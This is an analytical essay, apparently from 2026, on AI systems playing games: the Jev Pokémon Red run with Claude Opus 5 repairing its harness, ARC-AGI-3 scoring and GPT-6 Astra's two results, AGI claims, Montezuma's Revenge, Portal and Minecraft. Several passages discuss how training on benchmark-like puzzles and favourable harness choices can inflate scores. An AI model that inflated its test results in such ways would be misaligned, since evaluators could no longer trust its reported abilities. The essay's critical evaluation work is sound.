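Jev, a system made by TypeSafe AI, finished Pokémon Red on 23 September 2026, after less than a week of play. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes it as a decision model. It receives a list of options with some facts about each, and returns a choice and a confidence figure. It can't write a sentence or see the screen, and it can only choose from the list.

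Software written for the project turned the game's state into these options. Andrew Boyd, whose company sells a platform for building AI agents, ran the project. Claude Opus 5 monitored the game log, and when Jev got stuck, Opus 5 changed the options or their wording. Viewers sent tips through the chat, and the useful ones also went into the options.

The project recorded 474 changes to the harness in less than seven days, so the version of the game presented to Jev changed about every 21 minutes on average. Most entries describe a failure and its repair. Jev walked into one opponent's closed door 53 times, and it crossed a single ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Some repairs affected all of Jev's decisions. For example, Opus 5 cut the text sent to Jev by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words, because TypeSafe's notes suggested that this suited the model.

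Jev made every choice, but a list of options already contains much of the answer. If the choices are to heal the team, buy supplies or enter the next cave, whoever wrote the list has already worked out that these things are worth doing and how to do them. Christian Mathiesen found out how much this matters when he built a second Jev player. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that his first version, in which Jev picked the buttons itself, "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins. His later version gave the same model a list of legal options.

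Jev arguably played a simpler game, which Opus 5, Boyd and the viewers kept rewriting until Jev could win. Two experiments would show how much Jev contributed. Boyd could start a new game with the final harness and allow no more changes, as Zhang did with Gemini. He could also replace Jev with a program that picks at random from the list of options, since a good enough list might get even that program surprisingly far. Tom's Hardware mentions neither experiment.

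This division of labour can work very well. Karten and colleagues ran a public competition on their Emerald route for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the winning team also separated planning from play. A language model broke the route into smaller goals and wrote a program for each one. The team trained small neural networks to imitate these programs, then improved them with reinforcement learning. The resulting system finished the route in 40 minutes 13 seconds, while the best entry in which a language model played directly took almost an hour and a half. The winning team's language model did its work before the timed run, whereas Opus 5 did much of its work during the game, each time after seeing what had gone wrong.

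In the Jev run, Opus 5's behavior is more relevant to assessing danger than Jev's. Opus 5 diagnosed failures in another AI system and repaired its software. This is part of AI research, and automating that research is one of the abilities that safety thresholds cover. The run is only weak evidence of this ability, because failures were obvious from the log, a failed repair wasted only a few minutes, and Boyd and the viewers helped. Nobody has published how many of the 474 changes Opus 5 made without their help.

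The Tom's Hardware headline also makes a misleading comparison. It says Jev succeeded "where traditional chatbots stalled for months", and the article notes that Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't finished Red by January. That is true, but Opus 4.7 finished Red four months before Jev did, and Gemini and GPT models had finished a version of the game in 2025.

### What executives celebrated and what developers wanted to measure

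When Gemini won its fifth badge, Google's Logan Kilpatrick noted that the next best model had three, "though with a different agent harness". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied with a joke about "Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". Pichai was less careful than Kilpatrick when Gemini first completed the game. He announced it on social media with "What a finish!", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*, and didn't mention the harness. He later praised a Gemini win on stage at the company's annual conference.

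None of this resembles Musk's warning after the Dota 2 match, and neither executive claimed that Pokémon showed general intelligence. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* went further. It acknowledges the "significant technical support" but calls the skills the game requires central to general AI. It includes visual navigation among those skills, although Gemini had played about as well with no picture at all.

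The developers' case for the test is more modest and mostly convincing. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in January 2026, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University explains that ordinary benchmarks grade answers to separate questions. Pokémon tests a model's decisions towards one goal over a long period, which is closer to how people want to use AI agents. Hershey says the game lets him quantify a model's progress, and that he shares lessons from building the harness, such as how to design a memory system, with Anthropic's customers.

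Karten and colleagues offer some evidence that Pokémon measures something other tests miss, though it comes from competitive battles, not the adventure. They compared 16 models' battle results with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Two factors explained 91% of the variation in the standard scores but only 27% of the variation in battle results. They call battling "nearly orthogonal" to the other tests. That seems too strong, since one benchmark correlated at 0.77 with the battle results, and 16 models is a small sample.

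One problem with Hershey's claim to track progress in numbers is that most streams show a single run of each model, and runs vary a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest attempt at the short Emerald route took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness. Luck can affect a full game even more. When earlier Claude models got stuck in caves, they used an ability to dig their way out, which reset the puzzles they had already solved. Viewers of Opus 4.7's run pointed out that it had thrown away an item that teaches this ability.

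The streams also have no common rules. Karten and colleagues note that developers count "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions, which makes it hard to compare GPT-5's 6,470 steps with o3's 18,000 actions. The two totals would be about equal if each of GPT-5's steps contained three button presses and each of o3's actions only one. The choice of measure can also change the rankings within one competition. The team that finished the Emerald route in the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time, while the winner used 1,608 steps.

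These problems matter more for ranking models than for improving a harness. *Research Notes*, by an anonymous friend of Bradshaw's, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Hershey's basic harness. A fair ranking would need this kind of test, but few people repeat full runs of Pokémon because they take so long and cost so much. In April 2025, someone at Anthropic already doubted that the game would remain a useful benchmark, telling Engadget that Claude might get "a little bit better" and beat it, after which the test would no longer be interesting.

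Readers of *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* also argued about whether Zhang's changes during the first run were cheating. One thought they weren't, because companies that use AI also have developers who notice failures and add special handling for them. This is a good point, and it also applies to misuse, since a criminal can build a harness too. But Zhang could watch Gemini fail for weeks at no risk, while someone attacking a real network might be noticed after the first few failures.

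The same reader then argued that AI agents will become capable through many narrow fixes like this, which won't add up to a general ability to pursue goals and so won't lead to dangerous misalignment. The later runs are evidence against the first part of that argument. In 2025 Gemini needed a text version of the screen and specialist helpers. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Fable 5 finished a remake of the same adventure a year later without either, so the model itself now does much of what those aids used to do.

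## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim of an "AGI era"

Language models' training data covers much of Pokémon's story, which gives them an advantage when they play it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed to remove that advantage. It consists of small puzzle games that the foundation's own studio invented, and players get no instructions. The best model scored 0.5% at release. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, and OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive suggested that AGI had arrived.

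### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The player has to work out what they control, what the other objects do and what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

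The designers relied only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also aimed to keep only levels that random play solved at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they tolerated some lucky wins on the introductory levels.

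The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, called "semi-private", which carry a small risk of leaking because the models run on their developers' servers. The other 55 are for a competition whose entrants run offline on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The offline rule excludes models available only over the internet.

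Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated ARC's number codes into colours without being given the code. This is good evidence that it had seen a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show whether Google had aimed for a high score.

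### How the scoring works

For each level a model completes, the foundation compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can contribute more than 100%. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

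Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21. A model that completes only the first three levels, using as many actions as the human baseline, gets 6/21, or about 29%, while a model that completes all six using twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The score is therefore not the share of games a model can finish. In March, a model could have reached 0.5% by completing only the introductory level in about one game in ten, using as many actions as the baseline.

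The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who failed don't affect it. Suppose four of the ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 90 actions. The foundation takes the higher of the two middle values, so the baseline is 40. A model that needs 40 actions gets full marks, and has done at least as well as eight of the ten people, including the six who failed. The standard is more selective on harder levels because fewer people complete them.

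OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The company had an interest in a low human figure because it was arguing that the test had understated its models' abilities. But the average must be well below 100% if many testers failed to finish, and a model with a perfect score is better at these games than an average member of the public.

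Other features of the baseline make it easier to beat. Participants received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few actions, so they had a reason to hurry. The formula also counts only moves in the game, so thinking longer doesn't lower a score. People were far cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid them about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each.

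People also saw a coloured picture, while the models received each screen as text, with a value for each of its 4,096 cells. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results on the benchmark to perception rather than planning. The foundation had concluded the opposite, because some models that scored zero on a game could solve it from the same text with a better harness. If perception matters a lot, early models' scores partly reflect difficulty in reading the screen, and the later gains don't all come from better reasoning.

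### The scores from March to September

The table shows how the best score on the semi-private games rose. The Standard harness is the foundation's minimal setup, which is the same for every company's model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
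| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5's figure may be slightly low because the foundation had little time before the release and tried only one reasoning setting.

Astra was not the first system to score about 99% on a version of the benchmark. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reported about 99% for two Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, but on the 25 public games, which are easier. Their harness, Schema, had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. The score was self-reported, and replays helped raise it. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it again and the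 researchers kept the better result.

The foundation never counts public scores as official because designers can study those games. It released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. It found that harnesses tuned on a few games could fail badly on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's result was more impressive than Schema's because the games were hidden and neither of its harnesses contained advice about them.

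Companies have released newer models since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Claude Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Newer models can't improve much on the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but the Standard harness still leaves room to tell them apart.

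### What the second harness preserves

A reasoning model writes a long private chain of thought before a short visible reply. With the Standard harness, only the reply carries over to the next turn. If Astra works out in its chain of thought that a red block opens a door but replies only with "move left", it has to work that out again next turn. It can avoid this by including the discovery in its reply, so the score depends partly on how well a model chooses what to include.

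The version of this harness that OpenAI examined in July limited the model's memory in a second way. It kept at most 175,000 characters of the conversation and deleted the oldest messages beyond that limit. Since one screen takes at least 4,096 characters, the model had access to at most about 42 past screens, while at least one of Astra's games ran to more than 700.

The Provider Adapter changes both. It keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, in a form the foundation can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary (called compaction), as Hu's Pokémon harness did. Both settings are general features of OpenAI's programming interface. When OpenAI turned them on for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text.

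ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
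| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% in the harness where it has to rebuild its understanding every turn and 98.6% in the one where it can keep it. At high effort, the scores are 54.8% and 99.9%. The effort setting makes a large difference only in the first harness.

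Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. When private reasoning is switched off, the model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that thinking in private and lose it. This is a guess, but it would fit the near-perfect results when no reasoning is lost.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all used the same plain interface. The Provider Adapter figure is better for judging what Astra can do in practice, because developers can turn on the same features. It is also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It is better for assessing danger too, since somebody misusing a model would have no reason to switch off its memory.

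The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mixes scores from two harnesses. It lists Astra at 99.9% with the memory features, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2% without them. OpenAI discloses the different harness in a footnote but doesn't explain that the other two scores came from the less favourable one. The table exaggerates the improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the features on, and on easier games, so Astra would still lead it by roughly 60 points in a fair comparison.

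François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test and co-founded the foundation, accepts such features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if all users can access them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses built for these particular games. The foundation now publishes results from both of its harnesses.

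### Who said that AGI had arrived

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. This is true with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. Greg Brockman, the company's president, went much further, calling the release the start of "the AGI era". He expected people to look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived."

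AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, made the same complaint within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him calling Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a test that lists ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

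Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Forrester, a consultancy, decided that AGI had arrived by a definition it had published in August 2025. The first stage of that definition covers software that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. This is a much lower standard than ARC Prize's, and it is odd to call domain-specific software "general".

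The foundation called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It pointed to the limits of the test, whose games are small, follow fixed rules, and have definite goals. ARC Prize's earlier post, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, had described the games as making the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. The foundation's later wording is better supported. Learning an unfamiliar system through a few careful experiments is useful in many jobs and would also help an intruder in an unfamiliar computer network, but a real network has defenders and can change during the attack.

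Some sceptical coverage also went beyond the evidence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reported warnings from researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's account of its test does not support this. The official instruction in the foundation's paper contains little more than a statement that the model is playing a game and should try to win. The large difference between Astra's two scores came from memory, and even the lower score was twice the previous record.

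### Was it a jump?

ARC-AGI-3's short history makes a trend hard to establish. With the Standard harness, the record rose by about 7 percentage points from March to July, then by 22 with Opus 5 and 33 with Astra. As multiples of the previous record, these steps shrank from about 16 times to 4 and then 2. The rise over six months was extraordinary, but it is much less clear that Astra departed from that pace, since Opus 5 had quadrupled the record six weeks earlier.

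Chollet had announced a similar break before. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test on which models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He had good grounds, since reasoning models like o3 later became very useful for programming. But the foundation designs each new benchmark around what current models can't do, so models start near zero, and when they improve, the rise is likely to look dramatic.

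The foundation's analysis of Astra's play gives another reason to expect a steep curve. The foundation had expected AI systems that solved the games to need many more actions than people. Instead, models tended either to misunderstand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person. A model's score on a game might therefore jump from almost zero to nearly full marks when its partial understanding becomes complete. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It tracked objects, rules and plans in its own compact notation. In a separate test with a programming tool, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements.

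A model's developer might also have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated failure, and Ning agreed that the model had improved more broadly, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Astra came out later still, so OpenAI had even more time to prepare for this kind of game, though that doesn't show that it did.

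Combined measures are less sensitive to preparation for one test. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points per year, which predicts a gain of about 15 points over that period. The actual gain of 17 points put Astra less than two months ahead of the trend on this index.

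OpenAI's own results table suggests why. Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a few tests, including one of scientific work at a computer (64.6% compared with 22.4%), but only slightly higher on others. The score on difficult science questions rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, with little room left to improve, but the score on a life-science benchmark rose only from 59.9% to 60.3% despite having plenty of room. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, Astra scored 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7.

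In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on one of them adds only 1.4 points. Epoch's method is more elaborate than an average, but there too, a large gain on one test has little effect if most of the others improve at their usual rate.

Steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden rise on a single test, as in the 100-step arithmetic at the start. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* is the amount by which a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the games. If *x* rises in equal steps from −5 to −2.5, 0 and 2.5, the score goes from 0.7% to 7.6%, 50% and 92%. These invented numbers look a lot like the actual scores on ARC-AGI-3.

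The index is therefore evidence against a leap in Astra's general ability, but not against a leap in its skill at working out unfamiliar games. It also can't rule out a leap in some dangerous skill, because averaging would hide that too. OpenAI used other tests when it placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk.

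## GPT-6 Astra in Montezuma's Revenge, Portal and Minecraft

Most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 are secret, so that no model could have read about them. In September 2026 people also tried GPT-6 Astra on famous commercial games, which it could have read about, and several of these runs made the news. One of the games was Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent, had failed at it, and since 2020 it has been one of four tests for general AI in a well-known forecasting question.

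### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated early agents

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides a treasure hunter through a maze of underground rooms, collecting keys to open doors. The treasure hunter can jump and climb but hardly fight, and touching an enemy kills him, according to TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*. To reach the first key, which brings the first points, he must climb several ladders, make several jumps and avoid a rolling skull. DeepMind's early system scored no points, according to Aeon's *Teaching an AI to beat video games still takes human imagination*.

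In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN receives no reward until it reaches the first key. If the network's estimates of future reward are also close to zero, its learning target for every action is about 0 + 0.99 × 0, so it can't learn which actions are better. It must first reach the key by luck. If the route takes 12 manoeuvres and random play gets each one right one time in ten, random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. DQN trained on only 50 million frames.

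In October 2018, OpenAI reported a way around this by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. One neural network with fixed random parameters turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions were good for screens the agent had seen often and bad for new ones, so the size of the error could serve as the reward. Willison (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards*, quotes OpenAI's claim that this was the first agent to exceed average human performance on the game. It did so without human demonstrations. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*, the best version found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and occasionally all of them.

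A month later, a team at Uber presented a different method, called Go-Explore. Stanley and Clune (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, describe the general difficulty as "very infrequent or deceptive feedback". An agent that seeks novelty can still wander away from a promising place and never find it again. Go-Explore prevents this by keeping an archive of the places it has reached:

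1. It picks a place from the archive.
2. It returns there directly by loading a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there with random actions and adds any new places to the archive.
4. When it has found good routes, it trains a neural network to follow them even when random disturbances change the game slightly.

In the invented example above, an agent that can save its progress after each manoeuvre needs about ten tries for each of the 12, or 120 instead of a trillion. The best earlier method had averaged 11,347 points, and Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 without any human knowledge of the game. Go-Explore's use of saved states is its main weakness as evidence of human-like skill, because a person at an Atari console can't reload the game from any point. The final network didn't need to reload, though. Amer reports in *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games* that a later version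 beat more games and helped robots explore real environments.

Forecasters had trouble predicting later progress. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked the forecasting site's users to estimate the best score a model would reach by February 2023 without human knowledge of the game. Their median forecast was 1.08 million, about 25 times the actual best score of 43,791, which was around the level Go-Explore had already reached. Earlier forecasts had slightly underestimated progress. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019, but OpenAI's agent passed the average human in October 2018.

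### How the game became a test of general AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the best-known of these questions on 18 January 2020. It originally had a more ambitious title. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single unified software system that can do four things:

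1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges hold a conversation and try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
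4. Learn Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

"Unified" means a single system rather than a collection of separate programs, each built for one test. The system should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game.

The hard part of the fourth test for agents of that time was the 100-hour limit, which is 21.6 million frames at the console's 60 frames per second. The table compares this with the amount of play DeepMind's Atari agents used for each game.

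| Agent | Play per game | Multiple of the 100-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | about 910 hours | 9 |
| Agent57 (2020) | about 370,000 hours | 3,700 |
| Modified Agent57 (2022) | about 1,800 hours | 18 |

By January 2023, "weakly general AI system" had replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title, as Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) shows, but the tests stayed the same. Forecasters have complained that people who see only the title and the date will think the site is predicting something much bigger than it is. The four tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do most office jobs, which involve work lasting days or weeks. Some forecasters also suspect that many of the predictions are based on people's own idea of AGI instead of the listed criteria.

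The criteria could also make the date too late. A judge in a Turing test can ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon, and a commercial model would reveal itself as a machine by refusing. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't check whether a model stayed within the limit of ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. A system could therefore be far more capable than the author imagined and still fail the criteria on a technicality. These are good objections, and they make the date a poor guide to both general intelligence and danger.

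*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist's test of OpenAI's early browser-using agent, takes the opposite view. It treats the other three tests as long since passed and Montezuma's Revenge as the only one remaining, then concludes that Operator met even this one "per its original intention". The evidence is weak. Operator couldn't see well enough to play the real game, so it played a simplified platform game that the hobbyist had made with Claude. It got stuck on a ladder, and finished after the hobbyist told it to keep pressing "up". This shows that Operator could use advice to correct a mistake, which is interesting but falls far short of exploring 24 rooms of the original without help.

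### What a run by Astra would have to show

In September 2026 Joey Krug had Astra play Montezuma's Revenge. Applying the fourth test to a language model raises problems that hardly mattered for the agents of 2020, and each part of the criterion must be checked separately.

The simplest requirement is to explore every room. A high score doesn't prove this, since OpenAI's 2018 agent outscored the average human while usually missing two rooms. The system must also use "just visual inputs", so it can't read the player's coordinates from the game's memory, as most Pokémon harnesses do. Loading saved states, as Go-Explore did, would arguably break the rule about standard controls.

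Pauses are less of a problem because the criterion refers to "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which most naturally means time in the game, not time spent computing. On that reading, a harness may pause the game while the model reasons. This makes the limit much easier to meet for a language model, which doesn't have to learn by trial and error that skulls are dangerous and keys open doors.

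That advantage raises the most difficult issue, which is prior knowledge. Players have published maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and a model may have read many of them. The question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the amount of material about the game. A model that follows a remembered map could therefore satisfy the wording, but it's much less clear that it would have learned the game, and the 100-hour limit only makes sense as a test of how fast a system learns. A version of the game with rearranged rooms would help distinguish learning from recall.

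Visiting all 24 rooms would pass only one of the four tests. The Metaculus question resolves when someone demonstrates a single system that can pass all four, or when its developers credibly say that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. In October 2025 the median forecast was 17 October 2027. In 2026 the question was still open, with a median of 3 September 2027. A harder companion question, which also requires a complex manual task, had a median of 8 November 2030.

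### Portal

Portal is a puzzle game in which the player fires a device that creates two linked openings, and anything that enters one comes out of the other. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected Astra to the game. The game stayed paused while Astra examined screenshots and the character's position. Astra then sent a sequence of inputs, and the harness ran the game just long enough to carry them out. Finishing took 3,336 tool calls. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usual rates, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

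The full recording lasts about 24 hours, and the version without the pauses lasts about two. Astra therefore played for roughly two seconds per call, with pauses of around 24 seconds in between. Freezing the game removes most of the need for quick reactions, which some of Portal's later rooms demand of human players. Astra still has to solve the puzzles, so the pauses are reasonable if the purpose is to test spatial reasoning. They would matter much more for a claim that Astra can control something in real time, such as a robot.

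"Autonomously" in the headline is accurate if it means that nobody helped during the run, but a person had prepared the conditions. Playground.ru's *GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла Portal без помощи человека* notes that the position data was a feature of the latest version of the harness, which its developer had updated beforehand to use Astra's new way of managing a long conversation. The same article points out that Portal is old and well documented, so Astra may have known some of the rooms from its training data. Notebookcheck called the game "an unfamiliar 3D environment", which is true only in the sense that Astra hadn't played it before in that harness. Fans have made many Portal levels, and one published after the model's training would be a better test of whether Astra can solve such puzzles without remembered solutions.

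CozyBlaze was more careful than much of the coverage, saying that many problems remained and that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark, but those caveats soon disappeared from the coverage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* lists the ability to beat Portal "in just a few hours" among the model's merits, although the same outlet had reported the 24-hour figure.

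The result probably came earlier than many people expected. CozyBlaze hadn't expected it so soon, and in October 2025 Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) had a median forecast of July 2029 for an AI agent to win the game's sequel on its first run. Only 18 people had made a forecast, and the sequel is a different game, so this is weak evidence of a jump. There is also no series of earlier Portal scores to show how close Astra's predecessors came.

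CozyBlaze also recalled that one of OpenAI's goals in 2016 was to "solve a wide variety of games using a single agent". Astra comes closer to that goal than DQN did, because the same model played all the games in this section, but each game had its own harness.

### The potato farm

In the same month, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, streamed Astra playing Minecraft for 141 hours. Astra got further than any other system had in that test. Most people heard about a different part of the run, from Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. A creeper, a monster that explodes, had destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items and the bed that marked where Astra would reappear after dying. Astra then spent several hours doing little except growing potatoes.

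The details in the article don't fit its headline, which describes Astra itself "being blown up by a Creeper". In Vals's account, an explosion destroyed the stored items, and Astra discovered the loss only later. The article also overstates the setback when it claims that this returned Astra's progress to zero. Astra lost its equipment and its starting point, but kept its notes and whatever it had built elsewhere.

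Hours of farming are weak evidence that Astra lost motivation, though Vals wrote that the model "appeared defeated" and Tom's Hardware turned this into "a distinctly human lapse in motivation". A player who has just lost everything needs food, and potatoes are a safe source of it, so the farming may have begun as a sensible plan that continued for too long. The notes could also have contributed. Astra recorded a reminder that a tall green object "was SUGARCANE, NOT creeper!", and a harness that keeps showing a model such warnings may make it overcautious. A small model in Hu's Pokémon test relied on one false note for more than 1,800 turns. Vals could test these explanations by restarting from the same point without the notes.

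The notes also suggest that Astra had trouble recognising what was on screen. They include a reminder not to waste another night "chasing dark pink pixels", which were pigs. Buttons and text on a web page are much easier to recognise than a distant animal at night, so this difficulty is consistent with OpenAI's claim that Astra "sets a new frontier on computer and browser use".

Google DeepMind's Gemini agents won in 27 hours a few weeks later, but this doesn't show that Gemini is several times better at the game. Those agents used programs to steer their characters, while Astra was apparently trying to identify animals by their colour.

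The Vals run is most useful for showing how badly Astra handled a setback after days of progress. A shorter test would have ended before the explosion and recorded only the success. Astra planned poorly by keeping everything valuable in one place, and it took a long time to notice the damage and longer to recover. An agent running a business or attacking a network for several days would also face setbacks like this. One run can't show how often Astra would fail this way, but it is a reason to test agents for long enough that something goes wrong.

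### World of Warcraft without a picture

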